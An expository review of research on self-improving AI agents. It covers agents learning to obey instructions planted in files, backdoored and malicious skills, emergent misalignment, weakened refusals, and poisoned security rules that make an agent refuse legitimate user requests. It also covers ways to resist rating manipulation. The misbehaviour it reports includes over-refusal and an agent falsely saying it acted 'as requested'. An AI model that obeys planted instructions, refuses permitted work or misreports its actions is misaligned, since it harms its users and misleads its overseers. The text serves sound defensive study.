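| 12 praised conversations about files with no task | 0% |
| 12 praised tasks and 12 praised readings of files with no task | 35.0% |
| 12 praised tasks and 12 cases praising the agent for leaving an unrequested task alone | 5.8% |

Attack success stayed at 0% when the agent was praised for reading files that contained no tasks, so learning from praise did not by itself make it vulnerable. Adding those conversations to the praised tasks barely changed attack success. It fell only when the added files contained tasks and the feedback showed that the agent should leave those tasks alone. The simple two-weight model gives the same pattern.

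Criticising the agent for doing the requested task also gave 0%, but is useless as a remedy because the agent stopped doing the task after the first two conversations, even though the user was still asking for it.

The drop from 35.0% to 5.8% is large, but each condition's result comes from a single library of skills, and a different library could have changed the comparison. In the main experiment, the three libraries for this model and task produced attack success rates of 0%, 95.0% and 62.5%. Testing each of the two libraries being compared 120 times reliably shows that one was safer than the other, but not how often the method would produce a safe one.

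The text of the skills is more convincing evidence. One library written for GPT-OSS-120B put 17 skills into every prompt. Seven told the agent to carry out instructions in files, eight more showed it doing so in their examples, and none required the user's permission. Only four of the 60 libraries in the main experiment produced prompts with a rule to ask the user before acting on such an instruction. With those four, no attack succeeded, and the agent still completed at least 94.4% of its user's tasks. The agent was following new written advice. It can't have forgotten its earlier caution, because its weights never changed.

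Even an apparently harmless example could teach the habit. In the drive task with Qwen3.8-27B, all six skills in the prompt concerned the format or tone of replies, but their examples showed the agent creating the file that the text had named, and attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time. Mentioning permission in the description of when to use a skill did not reliably help if the procedure left out the permission check.

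The habit carried over to more dangerous actions. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B seven skills that told it to carry out embedded requests, then planted 27 harmful instructions, such as instructions to delete a file or cancel a meeting. It obeyed in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. The researchers had picked the instructions after a first round of screening, so that rate is probably higher than it would be for randomly selected instructions.

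No comparable experiment on weight training separates forgetting from over-general learning. The agent's behaviour on the adaptation files suggests over-general learning. After training, GPT-OSS-120B did the embedded drive task in 100% of conversations, whether or not the user had asked for it, whereas the original agent did it in 64.7% when asked and 8.8% when not. But some loss of general caution could also have contributed.

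Marking the boundaries of file contents only partly fixed the problem. The researchers put markers around everything a tool returned and told the agent not to act on instructions inside them unless the user had asked. They tested this on two affected Qwen3.8-27B agents. The attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 37.5% in the agent updated by weight training, and from 97.5% to 47.5% in the one updated by skill learning. When an attack still succeeded, the agent reported that it had created the file "as requested".

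The feedback came from a program and was always correct. Every conversation in the adaptation phase contained a task the user wanted done, a very narrow sample of what people ask an agent to do. Real use would include emails with requests the user ignores, and these could supply some of the missing contrast. But people seldom thank an assistant for something it didn't do, so a system that learns from praise may never record those cases as good behaviour. The study covers short adaptation periods, not months of use.

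### Harmless training that weakens refusals

The agent in that experiment learned a recognisable version of what the user had praised, but training can also weaken a safety behaviour that has no obvious connection to the examples. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and then sent them 520 harmful requests. Another model scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Training Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct on just 100 school mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42 when training changed all the weights, and to 3.63 with LoRA.

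Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was much less affected. The same mathematics problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.11 to 1.38 with full training and left it almost unchanged at 1.10 with LoRA. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the LoRA result contradicts this. Harmless data can weaken refusals, but how much it does so depends heavily on the model and the training method.

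The effect also occurs outside language models. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found that training an image generator on harmless pictures could bring back the kinds of unsafe image that earlier safety training had suppressed.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that training on harmless instructions weakens a chatbot's refusals partly by making it forget its safety training. A chatbot starts as a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and further training makes it helpful and safe. Bach and colleagues trained two chatbots on different subsets of the same harmless instructions. The subset with the largest gradients weakened refusals most and left the models closest to their pretrained versions and furthest from the safety-trained ones.

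Many of these examples called for very short answers where the chatbot would normally have written longer ones. Learning to answer briefly could therefore be what disrupts the old behaviour, and a habit of brief, direct answers may also make the chatbot less likely to refuse. Forgetting and over-general learning can happen together, and a rise in harmful answers doesn't show how much each contributed.

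### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can do more than weaken its refusals. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that training on material such as insecure code could make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers to 40.7% of open-ended test questions after training on risky financial advice, up from none before.

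*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment, where a model can give harmful answers to harmless requests, from weakened refusals, where it helps with harmful requests. The paper reports that emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, even when training changes very few weights, but that researchers still disagree about why narrow training data has such broad effects.

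This may happen because the model already has internal patterns for characters who give bad advice, and strengthening one of them is an easier way to fit the training examples than learning a separate fault for one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by removing a small set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout training. The share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to a model that had never received the harmful training also produced misalignment, so the fault doesn't require the model to forget anything.

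*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the effects of narrow training depend on the original model. The model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow training, helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

When a company trains a model on user feedback, the danger depends on what users reward. Praising a model for a correct spreadsheet formula is very unlike training it on risky financial advice, but praising it for encouraging someone to gamble is closer. Harmful behaviour did spread from one task to another in Williams and colleagues' chatbots.

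### A geometric account and its assumptions

A model has billions of weights, but its safety behaviour seems to be sensitive to changes in relatively few directions among them. Springer and colleagues argue that training on an unrelated task still changes the weights in those directions, although a random update would almost entirely miss them. If 1,000 directions out of three billion were sensitive, a random update would have only about one three-millionth of its squared length in them.

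Their argument follows the path of the weights as training proceeds. Let g be the gradient at the start and t the amount of training. The weights have then moved by approximately:

−t × g + (t² / 2) × a

The term a describes how the gradient turns as the weights change. Even if g has no part in the sensitive directions, a may have one. Let γ be the size of that part, scaled by how sensitive each direction is. The movement that affects safety is then about γt²/2. Near the starting point, the damage is half the square of this movement:

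½ × (γt² / 2)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training would therefore multiply the early damage by 16. If the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows with t² instead, so doubling the training multiplies it by 4.

The result holds only if safety depends on a few sharply sensitive directions, the first updates nearly avoid them, and the training path then curves into them. The proof also treats training as a smooth path and covers only its early part. For simplicity, it assumes that the original model already gives exactly the desired distribution of answers to safety-related prompts, though Springer and colleagues say a weaker assumption would be enough.

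The damage that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if the three conditions hold. Their experiments support the first condition. They measured how far the completed updates overlapped with the sensitive directions, rather than the curve into those directions, because calculating the curve still takes too much computation for large models. The overlap score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones with full training, but did not clearly do so with LoRA.

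That is a serious limitation for agents like the ones Wang and colleagues trained, because OpenClaw-RL used LoRA. The geometry also can't explain the failures with MetaClaw, where the weights did not change. The geometry is a plausible explanation for why mathematics problems can weaken refusals, but an ambiguous lesson explains the authorisation failures more simply.

### Remedies during training

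Evidence is mixed for an obvious safeguard, a penalty for departing from the reference model. Bach and colleagues trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Compared with training without a safeguard, the penalty lowered the average rate over the four stages from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 16.6% to 17.8% for Qwen3-4B.

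*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that the penalty greatly reduced emergent misalignment but also stopped the model from learning tasks that required it to depart far from its usual interpretation. The two studies measured different kinds of damage and may have used penalties of different strengths. The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training, but Springer and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the loss of safety equals how far the new model departs from the old one on safety-related prompts.

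Replaying old safety examples addresses this gap, because each one shows the model how it should still respond to a dangerous request. *In-Training Defenses* concludes that mixing in carefully selected safety data is currently the best way to prevent emergent misalignment, though the extra training computation grows in proportion to the number of examples added. The choice of examples matters. Wang and colleagues' extra conversations about files without tasks were good examples of ordinary behaviour, but none of them showed the agent what to do with an unrequested task. Replay also may not protect against a reward that keeps favouring the bad behaviour, as with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot.

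A company can also leave out the examples most likely to do damage. Bach and colleagues calculated how much each example would change the model's weights, dropped those with extreme errors, and kept the 20% whose effect was closest to the median. Compliance with harmful requests fell to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0% in the three models. Keeping a random 20% gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so using less data explains only part of the improvement. The results for Llama varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points, and the method required 51% more computation.

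This filter could work badly in an update loop. An example changes the weights a lot when the model's current answer is very different from the desired one, as it is in many useful corrections. Discarding those examples could protect safety by preventing the model from learning what users were trying to teach it. The filter might also miss the authorisation problem, because the original agents already did most requested tasks. Praise for something an agent already does would usually change its weights only slightly, but it was enough to teach the wrong rule.

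Contrasting cases are the most direct remedy when a company knows which distinction the model is missing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 12 such cases removed most of the vulnerability. While learning from them, the agent still did 10 of the 12 tasks its user had requested, compared with 11 of 12 without them. However, the researchers did not test this remedy with weight training. Someone also has to notice the ambiguity before writing the cases. User logs will seldom contain such cases, so engineers would probably have to take praised conversations, remove the user's request, and reward the agent for leaving the task alone.

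## How agents that store lessons learn the wrong rule

In systems that store lessons, such as MetaClaw, the agent attempts a task, and a person, a program or another model judges the result. A language model then writes a lesson from the record, and the system saves it, often merging it with similar ones. When a related task comes up, the system or the agent searches the store for the closest lessons.

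Any of these steps can go wrong. The judge can rate a good result as bad, and the writer can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct judgement. The search can bring up a lesson that doesn't fit the task, and the agent can misapply a relevant one.

### What agents gain from stored lessons

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a system on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded only if it left the bank's database in the right state. It attempted each task four times, each time in a new simulated conversation.

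The researchers varied what the agent learned after each conversation. In one condition it kept nothing. In another it learned only whether it had succeeded or failed. In the condition with the most feedback, it also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

After a conversation, the model that had handled it wrote a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that". To make the lesson easier to find, it also wrote a question that a future agent might ask when it needed the lesson. An agent whose only feedback was that it had failed could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. During later conversations, the agent decided for itself when to search the stored lessons.

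| Model | No lessons | Success or failure only | Corrections as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded. For Mistral Large, the gain from corrections has a 95% interval of 5.7 to 15.7 percentage points. The gain from the bare verdict is less certain because its interval, 0.8 to 7.2 points, comes closer to zero.

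With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first pass through the set and 23 on its fourth. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without lessons, compared with 5 when it learned from verdicts alone. But an agent that had solved a task with corrections solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for an agent that had learned from verdicts alone. This may be because corrections helped agents solve harder tasks, which they solved less reliably.

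Each model also benefited from reading the other's lessons. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 17.0% with its own. Faulty lessons could presumably spread between models in the same way.

The test favoured the memory system because the feedback was always correct and the same tasks appeared four times. The three researchers ran each experimental condition only once, and all of them work for The Memory Company, which makes the system. Their results are good evidence that stored lessons help with recurring problems when the feedback is reliable, but the researchers didn't test new kinds of task or mistaken feedback.

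### A defence that refused its own users

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cycle to security. In its system, SED, a judge model reads everything the agent did during a task. If the judge finds harm, another model writes a security rule that describes the weakness, when the rule applies, what to check for and how to respond. An organiser merges similar rules and writes more general ones to cover them. Before the next task, SED selects up to three rules whose text most resembles the user's request and adds them, with the general rules that cover them, to the agent's standing instructions.

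SED cut the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49.0% to 0.42% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks both before and after.

General rules are useful because attackers rephrase their attacks. Le and colleagues tested SED against a program that keeps rewriting harmful requests until the agent complies, which succeeded 98% of the time against the undefended agent. Showing the agent records of past attacks cut this to 42.3%, turning the records into rules cut it to 28.1%, and grouping the rules under more general ones cut it to 17.8%. But a rule that is too general also forbids actions that were not part of any attack.

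Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested whether an attacker could cause this on purpose. Their attacker is a third party who can't give the agent tasks, rate its work or edit its rules, but can write something the agent will read. In a simulated Slack workspace, the researchers planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly labelled the episode harmful. The rule writer then produced a rule against adding anyone to any channel.

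A single episode doesn't determine the right rule. The agent had added somebody to a channel because of text it had merely read. The action was wrong because of where the instruction came from, but a rule against the action itself would also prevent the harm. In the authorisation experiment, agents also learned a rule that ignored who was asking, but they made the opposite mistake of carrying out tasks for anyone.

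| Situation | Rule that depends on who is asking | Rule against adding people | Result after the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text asks the agent to add an outsider | refuse | refuse | attack succeeded in 0 of 60 trials |
| User asks the agent to add or invite somebody | comply | refuse | agent completed 18 of 50 tasks |
| User asks for something unrelated | comply | comply | agent completed every task |

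Both rules block the attack, so a test that counted only successful attacks could not distinguish them, and the poisoned defence scored perfectly on that measure.

The agent in the main experiment was Nemotron, a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as judge and wrote the rules. Noor and Jiang built the set of rules ten times. Each time, they froze it and gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people. A comparison version of SED, which had learned from one ordinary attack but had not been exposed to the planted instruction, completed all 50 tasks.

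The agent refused at least one legitimate request in all ten poisoned runs and in none of the ten comparison runs. This is firmer evidence than the fall in task completion from 100% to 36%, because the five tasks in each run shared one set of rules and so were not independent trials. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, the agent completed 52% of the tasks.

A single planted instruction was enough to make the rule too broad, and planting more did not broaden it further. After a period of harmless use, the agent completed roughly 60% to 65% of the legitimate tasks, but the rule stayed in the store, and the agent still had trouble with adding several people at once. SED has no obvious way to discover this kind of mistake, because it learns only from episodes that the judge labels as harmful and so learns nothing from a needless refusal.

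Noor and Jiang also found that SED's released code for the AgentDojo test uses the benchmark's own answer key to decide which episodes were harmful. A real service would have no answer key, so they used SED's judge instead. The 0.42% reported by Le and colleagues may therefore reflect more reliable judgements than a deployed system would get.

### Which agents the attack can reach

If the agent ignores the planted instruction, there is no harmful episode for SED to learn from. Noor and Jiang screened several models with two planted instructions, one to add a user in Slack and one to add a payee at a bank. Nemotron obeyed in 15 of 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never obeyed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash didn't either, but its 16 trials came from a different screen that covered only banking.

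This resistance may not extend to other attacks. When Le and colleagues tested an undefended Kimi K3 in a different set of simulated workplaces, it followed planted instructions in 26% to 41% of trials, depending on the workplace.

Sixteen trials can also miss an occasional failure. If a model obeyed 5% of planted instructions, and each trial were independent, it would have a 44% chance of obeying none of 16 but a 92% chance of obeying at least one of 50. Since a single success can create the bad rule, an attacker who can keep trying can exploit a model that rarely obeys.

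Noor and Jiang describe the effect on gpt-oss-120b as weaker and more variable, because the rule writer sometimes produced a suitably narrow rule. This is hard to assess from their figures. The poisoned agent completed 44% of legitimate tasks, less than Nemotron's 52% in the second batch. They also say they counted only the two tasks that gpt-oss-120b performed reliably without the bad rule. Two tasks repeated ten times make 20 trials, but 44% of 20 is not a whole number. The result supports the claim that the attack can affect another model, but not a precise comparison between the two.

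Five more direct attacks on SED failed. The researchers couldn't make the rule writer copy their instructions into a rule, bury a useful rule under other entries, or get the organiser to write an unsafe one. False reports of completed actions did not fool the judge in any of 10 cases. In all 3 cases where the researchers split harm across several innocent-looking steps, the judge recognised it. These were small tests of one system, but they suggest that its main weakness is writing over-general rules.

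### Bad rules without an attacker

A mistaken judgement can produce the same kind of rule. In tests with harmless but sensitive tasks, SED's judge sometimes flagged harm when the agent added an internal colleague, made a legitimate change to a record, or summarised a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. The rule writer treats these episodes the same way as real attacks. Noor and Jiang saw this happen but did not measure how often.

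Le and colleagues measured how learned rules affected their agent's performance on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents assist with misuse. The agent scored 66.9% without any rules. Adding a fixed set of rules learned from real attacks reduced the score to 64.7% and raised the share of tasks the agent refused from zero to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Some of these tasks involved steps that looked criminal in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled them as harmful, and the resulting rules then blocked similar tasks.

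Those losses are modest, but the problem could be worse on a service where real attacks are rare. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, of which 10 contain a successful attack. The judge catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The rule writer then receives 10 real attacks and about 100 harmless episodes, so about 91% of the episodes it works from were flagged by mistake. A judge that does well on a test made up largely of attacks could therefore still fill a working agent's store with bad rules.

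### Two ways to narrow a rule

Both repairs that Noor and Jiang tested act before a rule enters the store. In one, the rule writer receives the attack alongside an example of similar but legitimate behaviour that the agent should still allow. A person has to choose the example. The idea comes from Membrane, an earlier defence that stores harmful cases alongside similar harmless ones.

The other repair is a release gate for rules. A model writes eight legitimate requests that involve the same kind of action as the attack but use new names and channels. The gate checks whether the rule would block any of these requests, and whether it restricts an action, such as adding or inviting people, regardless of who asked. If the rule fails either check, the rule's writer must narrow it while still covering the original attack. The writer gets two tries, and then the gate keeps the narrowest version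 that would still catch the attack.

| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Matched legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Gate | 88% | 60% |

The planted instruction still failed in all 60 trials in every condition, so neither repair weakened security against that attack. The gate's six-point lead on Nemotron is too small to show that it works better, and the matched example did better on gpt-oss-120b. The gate's practical advantage is that it produces its own test cases. On Nemotron, this helped with requests to add several people at once, which the agent completed in 8 of 10 runs with the gate and 3 of 10 with the single matched example.

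In the ten Nemotron runs, the gate left 15 rules unchanged because they already depended on who was asking. It narrowed nine others and failed to fix one. The agent still refused at least one legitimate request in five of the ten runs. Each run had its own set of rules, so the unfixed rule can explain the refusals in at most one of those five.

In the other four, the gate must have missed a fault in a rule, or the agent must have applied a sound rule too strictly. Noor and Jiang saw the agent make the second mistake, sometimes refusing a request that closely resembled the attack even though the rule allowed it. Rewriting the rule can't reliably fix this. Somebody would have to run the agent with the rule in place and see what it does.

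Membrane pairs harmful and harmless cases, but that doesn't fully protect it from poisoning either. Noor and Jiang cite results from its developers in which a 20% poisoning rate raised attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5% but raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

The gate is also limited because one of its checks is specific to rules about adding, inviting or granting access, the kind of action used in this attack. A rule about deleting files or issuing refunds might need a different check.

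### Other attacks on learned skills

An ordinary user may also be able to plant a lesson. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studied systems that write skills from records of completed tasks. The attacker, who could only submit tasks and read the replies, tried to create a skill that made the agent perform an unrequested action whenever a task contained a particular marker.

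In the main comparison, the agent completed the task and took the hidden action in 45.6% of trials with one skill-learning system and 51.1% with another. The attack worked better than those figures suggest, because the agent completed only about half of the marked tasks correctly and took the hidden action in more than 90% of those. A user who checked only the requested result would therefore usually have found nothing wrong.

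Models trained as safety filters gave inconsistent protection. Using one in place of the standard model cut the attack's success rate from 53.9% to 43.3% at the smaller of two model sizes, but raised it from 47.8% to 51.7% at the larger. In the main tests, however, half of the 40 records used to write the skill contained the attacker's marker. When only 5 did, the attack still succeeded 39.4% of the time. As with poisoned ratings, it's unclear how much protection many more honest users would provide.

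*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who only publishes skills in a shared library. Coding agents often imitate existing skills when they write new ones, and can copy malicious code into their own. Across the six models tested, agents did this on 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 tasks. Deleting the attacker's original skills didn't stop agents using three of the models from writing more infected skills, because the agents' earlier copies remained in the library.

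Existing scanners either missed many of the malicious skills or flagged too many harmless ones. A fixed warning in the agent's standing instructions worked much better, reducing the rate to at most 6.7% without a statistically significant loss in completed tasks. But the warning works only if the model follows it, so Wu and colleagues also propose quarantining new skills until they have a valid signature.

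### Whether small errors grow

Lessons build on earlier lessons, so a small fault could in principle become a large one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a June 2026 survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues, makes this argument. In its example, an agent's compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in each round of learning, which would amount to a 40% loss after 50 rounds.

The calculation is correct, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.605, but it is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent. It assumes that every round does damage at the same rate and that nobody repairs it. If engineers restored the agent to its original standard after every ten rounds, the loss would never exceed about 10%. As with repeated preference tuning, though, engineers could miss the decline if they compared each version only with the one before.

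The survey's own experiments tested whether attacks persist, but not whether they grow. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on two open-source assistants running on GPT-5. One of them, Hermes, writes new skills automatically and saved all 40 attacks as lasting skills. When the researchers instead installed the skills through a route that has a security scanner, the scanner blocked only one of the 40. The survey's conclusion gives a different figure for the scanner, 5 out of 8, and doesn't explain the difference.

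The other assistant was OpenClaw, the agent used in the authorisation experiment. It asks for the user's approval before saving new material, and it stopped all 40 attacks at that step to wait for approval. Lin and colleagues count this as a 100% block rate, but they did not test how users would respond to the requests. A user who approves every request without reading it would get no protection.

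The clearest evidence that faults can grow comes from shared skill libraries. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the libraries ended up containing 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted, because agents kept copying them. The faults in the other studies lasted but did not grow. Planting more instructions did not broaden SED's rule. The hidden action that Luo and colleagues planted succeeded between 42.2% and 46.7% of the time throughout five rounds of harmless updates, with no clear trend. These results suggest that a bad lesson multiplies when agents use it as a model for new ones, and otherwise tends to stay in the store until somebody removes it.

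## How to collect and weight feedback so that a few users cannot steer it

False feedback does no lasting harm if a company stops it before a system learns from it. The company can limit how much each account counts, give some accounts more weight, or change how it combines ratings into an update.

### Caps on each account's influence

Suppose an attack needs 200 false ratings. Without a limit, one account could submit them all. If the company counts only five ratings per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. The cap also discards honest feedback, mostly from the heaviest users, who may know the product best. Capping each account at five ratings per subject would discard less honest feedback, because an attacker has to rate the same subject repeatedly and most honest users don't. But the company would need software that recognises when differently worded conversations concern the same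 subject.

A cap only raises the attacker's costs. At 50 cents an account, 40 accounts cost $20, and even a cap of one rating per account would raise that only to $100. The spammers who attacked Gmail created thousands of accounts. The company can make new accounts more expensive by requiring a phone number or ignoring ratings from accounts less than a month old. Neither measure stops an attacker who steals accounts, because those accounts already have a phone number and a long history of ordinary use. Hilel and colleagues did not include a cap in their experiments on poisoned ratings, so the case for caps is also based on calculations like this one.

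### Deciding which users to trust

A company can also judge accounts by their behaviour. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways to separate helpful users from trolls. The task was to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe, about ten per user. In most tests half the users were trolls, and an ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

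To find the trolls, the researchers split the messages into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious, and a user with many suspicious labels is probably a troll. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages. "Gaslight" trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and always label them safe.

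| What the researchers removed before training | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then other suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the troll data (impossible in practice) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter achieved most of the possible improvement against ordinary trolls, although it was quite inaccurate. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. If those figures refer to wrongly labelled messages, the filter removed nearly half of the correct labels but still helped because it cut the share of wrong labels in the data from 40% to about 18%.

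None of the methods that Ju and colleagues tried beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. They suggest that this is partly because nobody had labelled any of the hard messages correctly, so the classifier had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels. An attacker who rates replies on an obscure subject has the same advantage. Trust weighting is therefore likely to work least well where a few poisoned ratings have the most effect.

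The researchers also looked at real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality. A method that considered a user's other messages identified the poor ones more accurately than one that judged each message separately. But these users had not rated anything, so the test supports using the method to spot troublesome users and doesn't show whether it can spot false ratings.

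The closest later test used Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from 2024. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, start from the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT sometimes shows its users. They propose taking the two replies from two models of unequal quality. A user who reads carefully will usually choose the stronger model's reply, while a careless one will choose almost at random. In their model, the chance that a user chooses the stronger model's reply is:

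1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a perfectly attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a user with an η of 0.98 chooses the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an η of 0.2 chooses it about 27 times in 50. An algorithm estimates each user's η from these counts without using the text of the prompts or replies.

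Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, kept the most attentive 80% of users, and trained a model on their choices with direct preference optimisation. Filtering raised the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one by 1 to 6 percentage points across four settings, for example from 58% to 64%. The drawback is that the company has to show users replies from a weaker model, because filtering did not improve the win rate when both replies came from the same model.

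The simulated users were careless rather than hostile. An attacker could earn a high score by choosing sensibly in 45 comparisons and lying in the five that matter. A stolen account might already have a high score, in which case trust weighting would give the thief more influence than a new account would.

### A mathematical limit on false votes

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the damage that false votes can do under an unusual training method. A program makes a random change to a small part of the model. Users then vote between the changed version and the best one so far, and the program keeps the majority's choice. (An automatic test can replace the users.) The program repeats this a fixed number of times and learns only which version won each round.

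Let b be the number of comparisons, s the number of votes in each, and m the largest number of votes the attacker can falsify in each. According to the theorem, the chance that the false votes change the final model is at most:

b × (2m + 1) ÷ √(2πs)

With 10 comparisons, a million votes in each and five false votes in each, this comes to 10 × 11 ÷ 2,507, or 4.4%.

The proof uses the fact that m false votes can change a result only when the honest vote is within m of a tie. At most 2m + 1 vote totals are that close, and each one is unlikely when there are many voters. Adding up the risk over all the comparisons multiplies it by b.

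The proof appears to understate the chance of each total by a factor of two. For 100 votes, it gives 4.0% as the highest chance of any one total, but a fair coin tossed 100 times has an 8.0% chance of landing heads exactly 50 times. The limit should probably be doubled, to 8.8% in the example.

Even in its published form, the limit protects only against very small attacks, because it falls with the square root of the number of votes. If the attacker falsifies 100 votes (one in every 10,000) in each of the ten comparisons, the published limit is 80% and the doubled one exceeds 100%, which guarantees nothing. The paper's main experiments used 150 or more comparisons on 7,473 school mathematics problems. At that size, the limit exceeds 100% if the attacker can change just one result in each comparison. These are worst cases, because the calculation assumes that honest voters split evenly every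 time.

The theorem does not cover ordinary weight updates, where every rating pushes the weights in its own direction. Two hundred ratings about an obscure subject still push the model towards the attacker's answer even if a million people like the model as a whole, because those people never rated its answers on that subject. Labiad and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't apply to standard reinforcement learning methods. They suggest using their method after ordinary training, but that would not remove anything the model had already learned from poisoned ratings.

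The model can learn only a little in each round, which protects it but also limits the method's usefulness. After 300 comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the mathematics test rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. With human voters, each comparison would be a separate A/B test. The experiments measured learning and privacy but did not include a poisoning attack. Honest votes can also mislead this method, since users may well prefer the more flattering of two versions.

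### Rules that give raters no reason to misreport

Some raters exaggerate their real preferences to get more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a training rule can remove this incentive. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

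The proof that existing methods fail this test includes an example with two raters. The first cares only about brevity, the second cares only about warmth, and training picks the reply with the highest total value.

| | Brevity | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, reply A wins and the first rater gets a value of 0.5. The first rater can do better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Reply A's total then falls to 0.5, so reply B wins, and the first rater gets 0.75 while the second gets nothing. In the worst case, one rater who misreports their preferences this way can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

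*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about preference tuning that combines anonymous ratings. Under its assumptions, a rater always gets more of what they want by exaggerating a preference further. A user could exaggerate by always choosing a kind of reply they only slightly prefer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof rule with k raters gives the group at most 1/k of the value it could have had. This result doesn't establish how much a typical group would lose. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem that, broadly, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter fails when everybody else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two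 fixed options fails when both are bad.

One proposed compromise uses medians. Suppose three raters want warmth to have a weight of 0, 0.4 and 1. The average is about 0.47 and the median is 0.4. If the third rater claims to want a weight of 10, the average rises to about 3.47, but the median stays at 0.4. The method estimates every rater's weight for each feature of a reply, takes the medians, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. A rater can gain only a little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

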